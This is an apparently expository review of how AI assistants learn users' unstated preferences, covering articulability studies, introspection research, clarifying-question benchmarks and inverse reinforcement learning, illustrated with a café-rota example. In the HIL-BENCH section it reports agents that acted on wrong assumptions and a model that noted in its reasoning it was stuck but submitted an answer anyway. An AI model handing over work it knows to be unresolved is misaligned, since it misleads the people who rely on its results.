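Spangher and colleagues put the share of a preference that can be expressed in words at 85 percent or more for coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 percent for humour, fiction and peer review. They had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but it was fairly easy to describe, even though it was hard to check with a program. One of the best criteria for jokes was whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal. This criterion works only because the language model applying it can already recognise misdirection.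 Ryle's bad chess player knew all the right maxims and still played badly. A high share therefore depends on the skill of whoever applies the criteria as well as on good criteria.

Two people also read texts that the full model had rated much more accurately than the worded model did. They most often noted clear writing, a twist, or something new in the idea or style. These qualities are easy to name but hard to judge in a single text. When the researchers used a language model to check whether a joke relied on a move that regular readers would find too easy or overused, it flagged 99 percent of jokes, presumably because it could not tell what those readers had seen before. In another test, they gave the worded model people's judgments of the most similar texts in the training data. This closed 46 percent of the gap for citations and none of it for jokes. At least for citations, then, much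 of what the criteria missed was ordinary contextual knowledge of the surrounding field.

The gap also tends to be larger when more people take part in a judgment (rank correlation 0.46 across 28 tasks). In academia, for example, the articulated share is 64 percent for selection as a featured paper, 61 percent for acceptance and 58 percent for citations. Spangher and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, but it is weak evidence for that idea because the number of judges mostly reflects the kind of judgment. One person accepts an answer, about four reviewers assess a paper, and a crowd votes. A prize committee may also have to defend its choice, which favours standards that its members can state.

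Pooling different communities can also create an apparent gap between the worded model and the full model. On four Reddit forums about books and long-form fiction, a worded model fitted to all four together predicted moderators' removals with an AUC of 0.606, against 0.889 for the full model. It scored between 0.696 and 0.837 when fitted to each forum separately with the same criteria. The forums gave the same standards different weights, so the low pooled score did not mean that the standards were especially hard to state. Splitting eight other tasks by subfield did not close their gaps, so this explanation works for some communities but not in general.

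### Could something else explain the gap?

One possibility is that the researchers missed some good criteria. To estimate how much, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If most criteria proposed in the latest round of searching are new, many more probably remain. Write *G* for the improvement in AUC from that round and *μ* for the estimated chance that the next proposal will be new. The value still undiscovered is then at most about

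*G* × *μ* / (1 − *μ*),

provided that searches tend to find the most useful criteria first. If a round adds 0.002 and 60 percent of its proposals are new, further searching should add no more than 0.003. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. But the same method leaves room for an improvement of more than 0.05 on five other tasks, including citations and press releases, so their shares in the table could be too low.

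Poor wording or a weak judge could also explain why the worded model does worse than the full model. The researchers rewrote the criteria to suit each of several language models and had those models score the texts again. The rewriting added at most 0.05, and only for peer review. The best combination of wording and judge reached 0.694 there, well below the full model's 0.777.

The more serious worry is that the full model may have learned cues that have little to do with quality. A story's posting time and place in the thread predict its upvotes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model does from the story itself. If early stories also tend to read differently from late ones, that difference could improve the full model's predictions even if the model had learned nothing about taste. When the researchers compared only stories with similar positions in their threads, the gap shrank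 by about 30 percent.

Spangher and colleagues also ran a much harsher test on 13 tasks, removing from the full model's scores everything that a list of suspect cues could predict. The full model stayed ahead of the worded model on only three tasks: story upvotes, citations and one about public comments. The researchers regard the other ten results as uninformative because the test also removes real quality. For instance, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer. Their reasoning is fair, but the gaps on those ten tasks remain unproven. The evidence is strongest for stories and citations, and the researchers do not claim to have established the gap for conference acceptance.

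### Choosing by stated criteria

An assistant often produces several drafts and has to pick one, so Spangher and colleagues tested how the models choose from a group, such as all the answers to one question. Their measure, selection regret, is how much more often people had also chosen the full model's first choice than the worded model's. For citations, the difference was 17 percentage points. When the two models picked different papers and only one was right, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the worded model. For stories, the difference was 6 points, and the full model did better on 13 of 16 tasks.

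A smaller gap can come with higher regret. Accepted answers to mathematics questions have a smaller gap than votes for answers, but their regret is 0.068, compared with 0.014 for votes. When the candidates are close together, even a slightly worse judge will often choose a different one.

Choosing by stated criteria may also sacrifice unstated preferences. To test this, the researchers had three language models write 18 stories or answers for each prompt, added the human-written ones, and ranked them all with both the worded and the full model. On average, the full model's first choice ranked at about the 70th percentile under the worded model, while the worded model's first choice ranked at only about the 60th percentile under the full model. For one prompt about a necromancer, the worded model's first choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored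 full marks for escalation and payoff but zero for voice. The full model's first choice was a quiet first-person account with the opposite scores.

Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Choosing by everything the full model has learned usually still satisfies the stated criteria, but choosing by the criteria alone neglects the rest. This is plausible, but no human judged the generated texts, and the researchers did not train a model to increase either score. The full model also receives the criterion scores as input, so some of the asymmetry is expected.

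### Learning what nobody stated

The full model learned from examples, so any advantage it has over the worded model comes from something a machine can learn, even though the listed criteria do not express it.

In another experiment, a language model described each story in 60 words without knowing its upvote count, and the researchers trained a predictor on these descriptions instead of the stories. With all 76,867 stories in the training data, it reached an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a predictor trained on the full text and 0.665 for the worded model. The descriptions therefore preserved about 77 percent of the full-text predictor's advantage over the worded model. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made almost no difference. Most of what mattered about a story could be put into words, but the criteria failed to express how readers turn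 those facts into a judgment, which the predictor could learn from enough examples.

None of this measures the preferences of one person. Spangher and colleagues write a judgment of a text *X* as

*P(X)* = *V(X)* + *A(X)* + *T(X)* + *ε(X)*,

where *V* is what programs can check, *A* is what criteria in words add, *T* is the articulability gap, and *ε* contains both noise and personal preference. If thousands of café managers had rated rotas, a model might learn that managers dislike leaving two new starters alone on a busy day. One manager's dislike of a particular pair on Saturdays would fall into *ε*. To learn it, an assistant needs evidence about her.

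The researchers do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge itself. Their argument depends on ruling out other explanations, and they cannot separate bodily from collective tacit knowledge. No specialist wrote criteria for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might well write better ones than the automatic methods did.

### Reasons people give for their own choices

The classic evidence on individuals comes from psychology. Nisbett and Wilson (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments, and that they often give mistaken reasons with complete confidence.

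In a well-known study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answer (here, Tide) from 10 to 20 percent. The students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

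People also said they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a baby drowns. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving students found the extract, but 86 percent of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

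An experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows offers an explanation. Women read a job applicant's file, in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then judged her and said how each fact had influenced them. The table compares their reports with the actual effects, and with guesses by observers who knew only what kinds of fact the file contained.

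| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about intelligence and very inaccurate about the rest, and the observers did about as well on each. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what causes such choices. Good grades plausibly make someone seem intelligent, so the readers' report about intelligence happened to be correct.

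This should worry anyone who plans to improve an assistant by asking its users why they rejected a draft. A language model trained on large amounts of human writing has presumably learned the same theories as the observers. If the café manager says that a rota "looks unfair", the assistant may have been able to guess that reason without asking. It may also not be why she rejected the rota, so her rejection is better evidence of what she wants than her explanation is.

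But people do know facts that observers lack. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's examples, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he is repeating a common theory about parties, but grant that he can at least check that his six worst enemies weren't there. The manager likewise knows what her lease says, so the findings give no reason to doubt her when she says that the café must open at seven.

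Memory for one's own past preferences is less dependable. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which high school students discussed busing children between schools for racial integration. A fellow student, secretly working for the researchers, argued against whatever view the group held. Most of those who had favoured busing came to oppose it, and on average they then recalled having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had said they would check these answers against the original questionnaire. If an assistant asks someone about their past preferences, the answer may therefore reflect only their current ones.

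Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own predictions were no better. The word pairs could have been one cause among several, so a student who cited her mother's detergent could also have been partly right. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have sounded silly. The studies also tested answers given after the event, so they do not show whether people would do better if told in advance to watch their own thinking.

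That last point became central to a long dispute with the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who defended verbal reports, especially what people say aloud while they are still working on a problem. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised psychologists had become over introspection. Follow-up research did not resolve it. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the original paper perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but noted that no research programme was continuing its experiments. The stocking experiment shows that people can be badly wrong about their reasons, but not how often this happens when they choose something that matters to them, such as next month's shifts.

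### What experts leave out

Experts describing their work may also skip steps without noticing, because with practice the steps of a skill run together and need less conscious attention. *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (Clark, Pugh and colleagues, 2012) starts from this problem in surgery, where trainees depend on experts for complete descriptions. Research in several fields suggests that experts often omit critical information about their judgments and decisions.

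Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for recovering such information. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* (Swaby, Shu and colleagues, 2022) describes the purpose of these methods as drawing out, recording and passing on tacit knowledge about how experts decide. An interviewer takes the expert through a task in small steps and asks at each one what they look for, what the alternatives are and how they choose.

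The same method can measure omissions. Researchers film surgeons teaching a procedure, such as opening an emergency airway through the neck, and transcribe what they say. They then interview other surgeons to build a master list of steps and decisions, and count how many the teachers left out. The count will be too low if every surgeon overlooks the same step, because that step will be missing from the master list too. A teacher may also leave out a step because the trainees already know it. The percentage left out can also change with how finely the list divides the procedure.

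Interviewers can also show experts something to prompt their memories. *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, a study of team thinking in the operating room, used video clips in interviews with nine experts about coronary bypass operations. The researchers recorded 137 distinct items: 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. We can't tell from the total how many of these the experts would have mentioned without the clips. But the interviews show that experts can put a great deal of their judgment into words when asked about a particular moment, which is much easier than describing everything they know.

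## Learning by asking questions

The café manager would mention her lease as soon as an assistant asked about opening hours, but she would tire of an assistant that asked about everything. According to decision theory, an assistant should ask a question if the answer will, on average, improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of the interruption. This average improvement is called the value of information, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966.

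### What an answer is worth

Suppose the assistant is choosing between two rotas. One opens the café at nine and saves £1,800. The other keeps the seven o'clock opening, trims hours on some quiet afternoons and saves £600. The assistant thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the café is obliged to open at seven, in which case opening late would cost the manager £5,000 in penalties.

| What the assistant does | Free to open late (80%) | Must open at seven (20%) | Average |
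|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at nine | £1,800 | −£3,200 | £800 |
| Opens at seven | £600 | £600 | £600 |
| Asks, then chooses | £1,800 | £600 | £1,560 |

Without asking, its best choice is to open at nine, which is worth £800 on average. The answer is therefore worth £760, and the assistant should ask unless interrupting her costs more than that. In general,

value of a question = Σₐ P(*a*) maxₓ E[*V(x)* | *a*] − maxₓ E[*V(x)*],

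where *a* runs over the possible answers and *x* over the possible rotas. The first term is what the assistant can expect if it chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is the best it can do now. If no answer would change the choice, the question is worth nothing. The cost is harder to pin down. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that people's performance on a task depends on when an interruption comes, so the same question may cost the manager more during the lunchtime rush.

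In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that makes this comparison at every turn. A language model proposes several descriptions of what the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, the model simulates the user's answer under those descriptions, works out what it would do next and scores the outcome. It asks the best question only if that question's score, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the score for acting immediately. On a test of planning household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences. An assistant trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried the same kind of calculation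 in four settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. It matched or outperformed the best hand-tuned confidence thresholds, with gains of up to 1.36 points of utility where the penalty for asking was high.

The assistant can also learn what the manager wants without asking. If she checks the rota before her staff see it, the assistant could draft the late opening and wait for her to object. If an objection costs £10 of her time and a question costs £5, drafting first is worth 0.8 × £1,800 + 0.2 × £590 = £1,558 and asking first is worth £1,555, so drafting is slightly better. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could easily correct an answer, their assistant often calculated by itself that a question would add nothing. But this depends on the manager noticing when the late opening is a mistake. If she misses one such mistake in ten, drafting first is worth only £1,482,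 and the assistant should ask.

### Constraints the assistant never imagined

In the example, the assistant asks about opening hours because it already gives a 20 percent chance to an obligation that nobody has told it about. If the possibility of such an obligation never occurred to it, it would value the late opening at the full £1,800, and every manager it simulated would be happy with that rota, so it would calculate the value of asking as zero. But if one café in five does have such an obligation, the true value of asking is still £760. The assistant would have applied the rule correctly and still reached the wrong answer, because the rule can only weigh possibilities that somebody has included.

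An open question, such as "is there anything that limits when you open?", might well bring out the lease. But it also scores zero, since none of the simulated managers has anything to mention. The assistant could assign a probability of, for example, 5 percent to "something I haven't thought of", but it would have to guess the potential damage, and the number wouldn't help it decide what to ask. This is a form of Kirzner's distinction between search and alertness.

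An assistant can add to its list of possibilities in two ways. A model trained on text about thousands of cafés may propose a lease without prompting, or it may come across something that suggests a new possibility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the model propose new descriptions after each message, so an answer about staffing might lead it to propose the lease. However, more reasoning does not reliably help, since they found that general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased.

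### How often agents notice a gap

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether AI agents notice that something is missing. They took 300 tasks that strong models could nearly always do, half software repairs and half database questions, and planted 1,131 gaps in them, three to five per task. About 42 percent of the gaps are missing facts, such as the time limit needed to count "quick pit stops". Another 36 percent are ambiguities, and 22 percent are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies the missing fact if the question targets a gap and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

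They score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Let *R* be the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and *P* the share of its questions that target a gap. Then

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

This stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. For example, an agent that resolves four of five gaps with 50 questions, only four of which are relevant, scores 14.5 percent.

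The table gives results for models from early 2026. A model succeeds on a task if at least one of three attempts is right.

| Model | Tasks | Success when told everything | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
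| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

Ask-F1 ranged from 19 to 62 percent on the database tasks and from 28 to 42 percent on the software tasks. The fall in success is larger than the questions alone would suggest, because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. A database task has four gaps on average. An agent with a 62 percent chance of resolving each gap, independently of the others, would resolve all four in about 15 percent of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 38 percent of tasks, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's score. A café rota is often less strict, since a manager can use one with a single flaw, but several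 small omissions still add up quickly.

Elfeki and colleagues also found that the models failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing a gap. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a database column for economic resilience even though the documentation stated that there was none. Claude noticed more gaps, but in 45 percent of one class of failures on the database tasks, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The researchers suggest that agents resolve fewer gaps in software because their extensive knowledge of general engineering practice leads them to fill a gap with the usual solution, which may be wrong for that project.

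In an experiment relevant to the blind spot, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions but no access to the databases. The share of gaps it resolved fell from a little over 60 percent to 11 percent, even though it could still ask any question. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which an agent can often see in the request itself. For the other gaps, it had to start work before it could see what was missing. The same should hold for the café. An assistant that has only the manager's message has little reason to ask about opening hours, but one that can read last year's rotas will see that somebody started at seven every day, even on quiet Mondays in January, and may ask why.

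The benchmark's simulated colleague counts very broad questions as irrelevant, so asking "is there anything else I should know?" only lowers the score, even though it is the most obvious way to uncover missing context. This rule makes scoring reliable, but a real colleague might have answered the question.

Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Scale Labs' public ranking for the same test, with 79.7 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 percent and Grok 4.7 with 76.0 percent. GPT 5.3 Codex was last with 4.3 percent. These figures appear to be rates of success in at least one of three attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent over both kinds of task in the ranking, compared with about a quarter in the original results, so scores from the two sources can't safely be compared. Even so, the best score within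 the ranking has roughly doubled since Opus 4.6, and the finding that leading models hardly ever ask for what they need is out of date.

Models can learn some of this skill through direct training. Elfeki and colleagues trained Qwen3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask about missing information. It earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of gaps it found. After 120 training tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. Training only on database tasks also improved performance on software tasks, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. That may be right, but every task in both fields contains three to five planted gaps, so the model could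 also have learned to expect several. A fair test would include many tasks with nothing missing.

### Missing words and vague words

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, approached the problem from the other side, by removing information from complete instructions and measuring the damage. They distinguish four kinds of information:

- Goals: what to produce. "Write the summary" does not specify the length or the reader.
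- Constraints: limits and rules, such as the budget for "a reasonable flight".
- Inputs: which file, database or tool to use.
- Background, which they call context: what a term means in this organisation, or who "the team" is.

They made 285 altered tasks from three benchmarks and ran agents on them with and without a simulated user the agents could question. The figures are averages over the models they tested, and a task again counts as a success if any of three attempts succeeds.

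| Source of the tasks | Complete instructions | Information removed | Removed, but the agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

Asking recovered a little over half of the loss on the first set, a third on the software tasks and a fifth on the office work. The size of the loss partly reflects how Pu and colleagues chose the tasks. For half of the MCP-Atlas set, they picked cases in which agents in their trials had always failed without the missing information. On those cases, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 100 percent to 14 percent, then rose to 70 percent when it could ask. On cases where earlier trials had shown that agents could work out the missing information, it scored 90 percent without asking.

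The kind of information that mattered most varied between sets of tasks. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 37 percent of tasks that lacked a constraint and 92 percent of those that lacked only background. In the office tasks, a missing constraint did less harm than a missing goal or input.

Giving an assistant a vague detail can be worse than leaving the detail out. In a separate trial on about 230 altered office tasks, the model Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 29.6 percent when the researchers had deleted a detail, but on only 19.2 percent when they had replaced it with something vague. One of the original tasks asks for spreadsheet headings in an exact shade of sky blue and for centred text. The vague version asks for "a specific shade of blue", which an agent can satisfy with any blue. The version with deletions contains the instruction "Make sure all cell values are in their cells", which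 is plainly missing something. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague phrases lead agents to make confident assumptions, while a deletion may let them see that they need to ask. They tested only one model this way, but the explanation is plausible. If the café manager asks for "sensible opening hours", an assistant may not ask which hours she considers sensible.

They also varied how much a question would burden the user, by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 what the user was doing. Across 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when the user was sitting beside it waiting to help, and 124 when the user was a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the willing user and 16.7 with the executive. The first 124 questions therefore raised the score more, on average, than the other 142, as the rule would predict if the model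 asked the important ones first.

### Choosing which question to ask

The question that removes the most uncertainty is not always the most valuable one to ask, though choosing it is a common shortcut. Uncertainty is measured in bits. An 80–20 guess about the opening hour has 0.72 bits, and a 50–50 guess about whether the manager wants the rota on paper or on her phone has a full bit, so an assistant using the shortcut would ask about the rota's format first. But the answer about opening hours is worth £760, and the answer about format is worth almost nothing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to information gain and calculate the value of each answer instead.

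Information gain is still useful for training, because a developer can calculate it without putting a price on every mistake. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to put questions to customers of a simulated shop. They knew each customer's true goal *G*, and rewarded a question *Q* by how much the answer *A* raised the model's probability for that goal:

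reward = [log P(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log P(*G* | *x*)] / *L*,

where *x* is the conversation so far and *L* is the length of the goal in tokens, the pieces of text that the model processes. An irrelevant question earns little, since its answer does not make the true goal any easier to predict. The simulated customer had to be strict and reveal details only in reply to specific questions. With a more generous customer, the model could earn the reward by asking anything at all.

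Before training, this model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent it was helping succeeded on 14.9 percent of tasks, slightly below the 15.4 percent it achieved with no questions. After training, the model asked 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8 percent. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that a language model judged to be good, success fell to 13.2 percent, so questions that look sensible can still be unhelpful. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised success by a small amount, 3.7 percent, and added only 0.3 steps per task.

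Another approach is to distinguish between the reasons an assistant might be unsure. An agent shopping for a shirt may have low confidence because there are hundreds of similar shirts, or because nobody gave a size. Only the second is a reason to bother the customer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has models report two scores at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. The agent asks for clarification when the incompleteness score passes a threshold. Half of the test tasks lacked a necessary detail. On simulated household tasks, using separate scores improved the F1 score for asking at the right times by 73 percent over a single confidence score, averaged over five models. The method needs no training, but it relies on models to report their own uncertainty, and Matsnev notes that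 they tend to be overconfident. A model will also report that a request is complete if it has not thought of the missing detail, such as the lease.

In *Vision*, a proposal without an experiment, An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue that a home assistant should distinguish a lack of data about a user from real variation in what she wants. If it knows only what most people prefer, it could ask whether she usually wants the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. If it knows her habits but not what she is doing, it could ask whether she is working at the screen. If she has no settled preference, they recommend that it stop asking unless the stakes are high, because more questions will not create a preference. The café manager's indecision about Mondays is an example, though the stakes there are probably high enough for the assistant to raise it once.

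### Simulated users who always know the answer

Almost all of these results come from tests in which a language model plays a user who knows the missing fact and can state it. Elfeki and colleagues require every gap to have a single exact answer and reject gaps with vague answers, such as "use an appropriate separator". Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the words they removed. Such tests measure how well an assistant obtains unsaid context, but they provide no evidence about tacit knowledge because they exclude anything a user could not put into a sentence.

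Tests that aim at less obvious preferences share this limit. In *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a travel benchmark from real requests to a Chinese map service and "implicit preferences" drawn from users' records, which they define as preferences that the user knows but the assistant cannot see unless it asks. Their method of sorting requests also has this limit. They ran two models three times each on every request, and classed the request as needing no questions if at least four of the six runs finished without asking one. A request that depended on a preference neither model asked about would therefore look complete.

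*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tested whether language models could identify all of a person's goals in 500 planning puzzles when some of the goals were hidden. No model asked a question unless told to, although the instructions did call for an immediate answer. When told to ask, the models performed much better on some types of puzzle. The answers again came from a language model that knew all the goals.

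### Showing examples to people who cannot describe what they want

Since the manager recognises a bad Saturday pair only when she sees it, an assistant can show her examples and ask which she prefers.

Suppose the assistant assigns a 10 percent probability to two particular people working badly together. It shows her two rotas that differ only in whether those two share a Saturday. Suppose also that avoiding a bad pair is worth three units to her in the choice formula used in preference learning, with *β* equal to 1. She will then pick the rota that separates them 95 percent of the time if they are a bad pair, and half the time if they are not. If she picks it, the assistant's probability rises from 10 percent to 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 17 percent. It takes five such choices in a row, on different rotas, to reach 74 percent. Ten members of staff make 45 pairs, so testing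 them all this way would take her a long time.

A complete draft is much more efficient, because it shows her every pair at once and she can point to the one she dislikes. It can also reveal issues the assistant has not considered. An assistant that has never thought of a lease will not ask about opening hours or offer a comparison that tests them, but its draft has to put a time at the top of each day. When the manager sees "9:00", she can object, even though the assistant did not know the time was in question. The calculation by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues leaves out this benefit, since it includes only corrections that follow from goals already on the list.

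However, people can only react to what a draft shows. A rota shows names and hours, so the manager may not notice that it takes someone over the weekly limit in their contract. If she rejects it because it "looks unfair", Nisbett and Wilson's experiments give reason to doubt her explanation. The assistant can test it with a second rota that shares the hours more evenly but keeps the same two people together on Saturday. If she still dislikes the rota, unfairness was not her whole reason.

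### What real people do after answering

Research with real users is scarcer. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compares an assistant trained on simulated users with the untrained version, scoring each by how much closer its questions brought the result to a reference image or description. The benefits of training carried over to people. On one measure of text similarity, the average gain was 0.035 with the trained assistant and 0.018 with the untrained one. People also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, an average of 2.81 compared with 4.90. With simulated users who could be asked anything, the trained assistant had asked more questions than the untrained one, so simulations can misrepresent how much work an assistant will make for people.

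In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied what people do after answering questions about their preferences. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock or renting a flat, each with three firm requirements. Half of the participants first answered two preference questions, for example whether they would fit the lock themselves or have someone install it. Everyone then received one recommendation that met all the requirements and two that each broke one requirement, such as a lock that could not be installed within the week. The faulty recommendations still matched any preferences people had given.

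People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations, asked for fewer changes and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a fault in the part of the decision that a question had covered. If the assistant asks the manager whether she prefers long or short morning shifts, she may be less likely to notice that those shifts now start at nine.

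Part of this effect may be harmless. People who answered questions got recommendations that suited them better, so they had less to change, and the experiment does not separate that from the effect of being asked. The researchers also set the requirements, and the manager may notice a breach of her own lease more readily than a paid participant notices a breach of someone else's rules. But people accepted more faulty recommendations, and the rule for when to ask does not account for this. In the café example, the manager is £3,790 worse off if she overlooks a late opening than if she catches it. Suppose 20 percent of drafts contain this mistake, and answering a question about shift lengths makes her 10 percentage points less likely to spot it. The question then costs her an average of £76 in missed mistakes, on top of the £5 for her time.

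## Learning by watching what people do

An assistant can also learn about the café manager from what she has already done, without taking any of her time. Her laptop holds a year of old rotas, and each one reflects dozens of small decisions. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences". AI researchers have a similar method called inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from a person's actions and searches for a reward, a way of scoring outcomes, that would make those actions sensible. It is called "inverse" because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and searches for actions that earn a high score.

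This only works if the person's actions serve their goals at least roughly. Researchers often assume that people tend to choose what serves their goals, with some random errors, as in the formula used for preference learning. The researchers then list possible goals, calculate how probable the person's actions would be under each, and favour the goals that make those actions more probable.

### One rota and two goals

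Suppose Priya, Tom, Jess and Omar cover the café's Saturday shifts, two in the morning and two in the afternoon. The manager always keeps Priya and Tom apart. She may do this because they work badly together, or because they are the only trained first-aiders and she wants one on each shift. The table gives the value of each pairing under these two goals.

| Pairing | If Priya and Tom clash | If each shift needs a first-aider | The first-aid goal, once Jess qualifies |
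|---|---|---|---|
| Priya with Tom, Jess with Omar | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Priya with Jess, Tom with Omar | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Priya with Omar, Tom with Jess | 3 | 3 | 3 |

When *β* is 1, she would separate Priya and Tom about 98 percent of the time under either goal. Every rota fits both goals equally well, so an assistant that starts out undecided between them will still be undecided after a year of Saturday rotas.

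The two goals lead to different rotas only once Jess qualifies as a first-aider. A manager who cares about the clash will still separate Priya and Tom 98 percent of the time, while one who cares only about first aid will do so two-thirds of the time. If the manager keeps them apart for five more Saturdays, the probability that they clash rises from 50 to 87 percent. But the assistant may have to write the first of those rotas itself. It would do better to ask the manager, and it at least knows from the old rotas what to ask about.

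The rotas also can't show how much she cares about avoiding a clash, because the formula depends only on *β* multiplied by the difference in value. A careless manager (*β* = 1) who thinks a clash lowers a rota's value by three units makes the same choices as a careful one (*β* = 3) who thinks it lowers the value by one.

### Telling goals from mistakes

A new first-aider can settle the question about Priya and Tom, but new situations do not always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that remains however many situations an observer sees. They divide a person into a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour,

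*π* = *p*(*R*).

Imagine that the manager did put Priya and Tom together once, in March. At least four explanations fit that rota and all her others:

- She wants good shifts and is fairly competent at arranging them, so March was a slip.
- She wants bad shifts, but plans so perversely that she nearly always gets good ones.
- She wants nothing, and produces these rotas whatever the reward.
- She wants to produce exactly these rotas, and always succeeds. March was no mistake.

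All four explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so an assistant cannot tell which is true by watching more. The difference matters because they call for different help. If the second were true, for example, the assistant should arrange bad shifts.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The second explanation is the first with a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, which adds almost nothing to the program. The third and fourth need only a few instructions beyond those that reproduce the behaviour. Every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so these two are close to the shortest possible.

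They argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer because it must specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for various goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. To work out what those people wanted, an observer would need to know the size of this bias for each product, but could not tell from the prices alone that the effect was even a bias.

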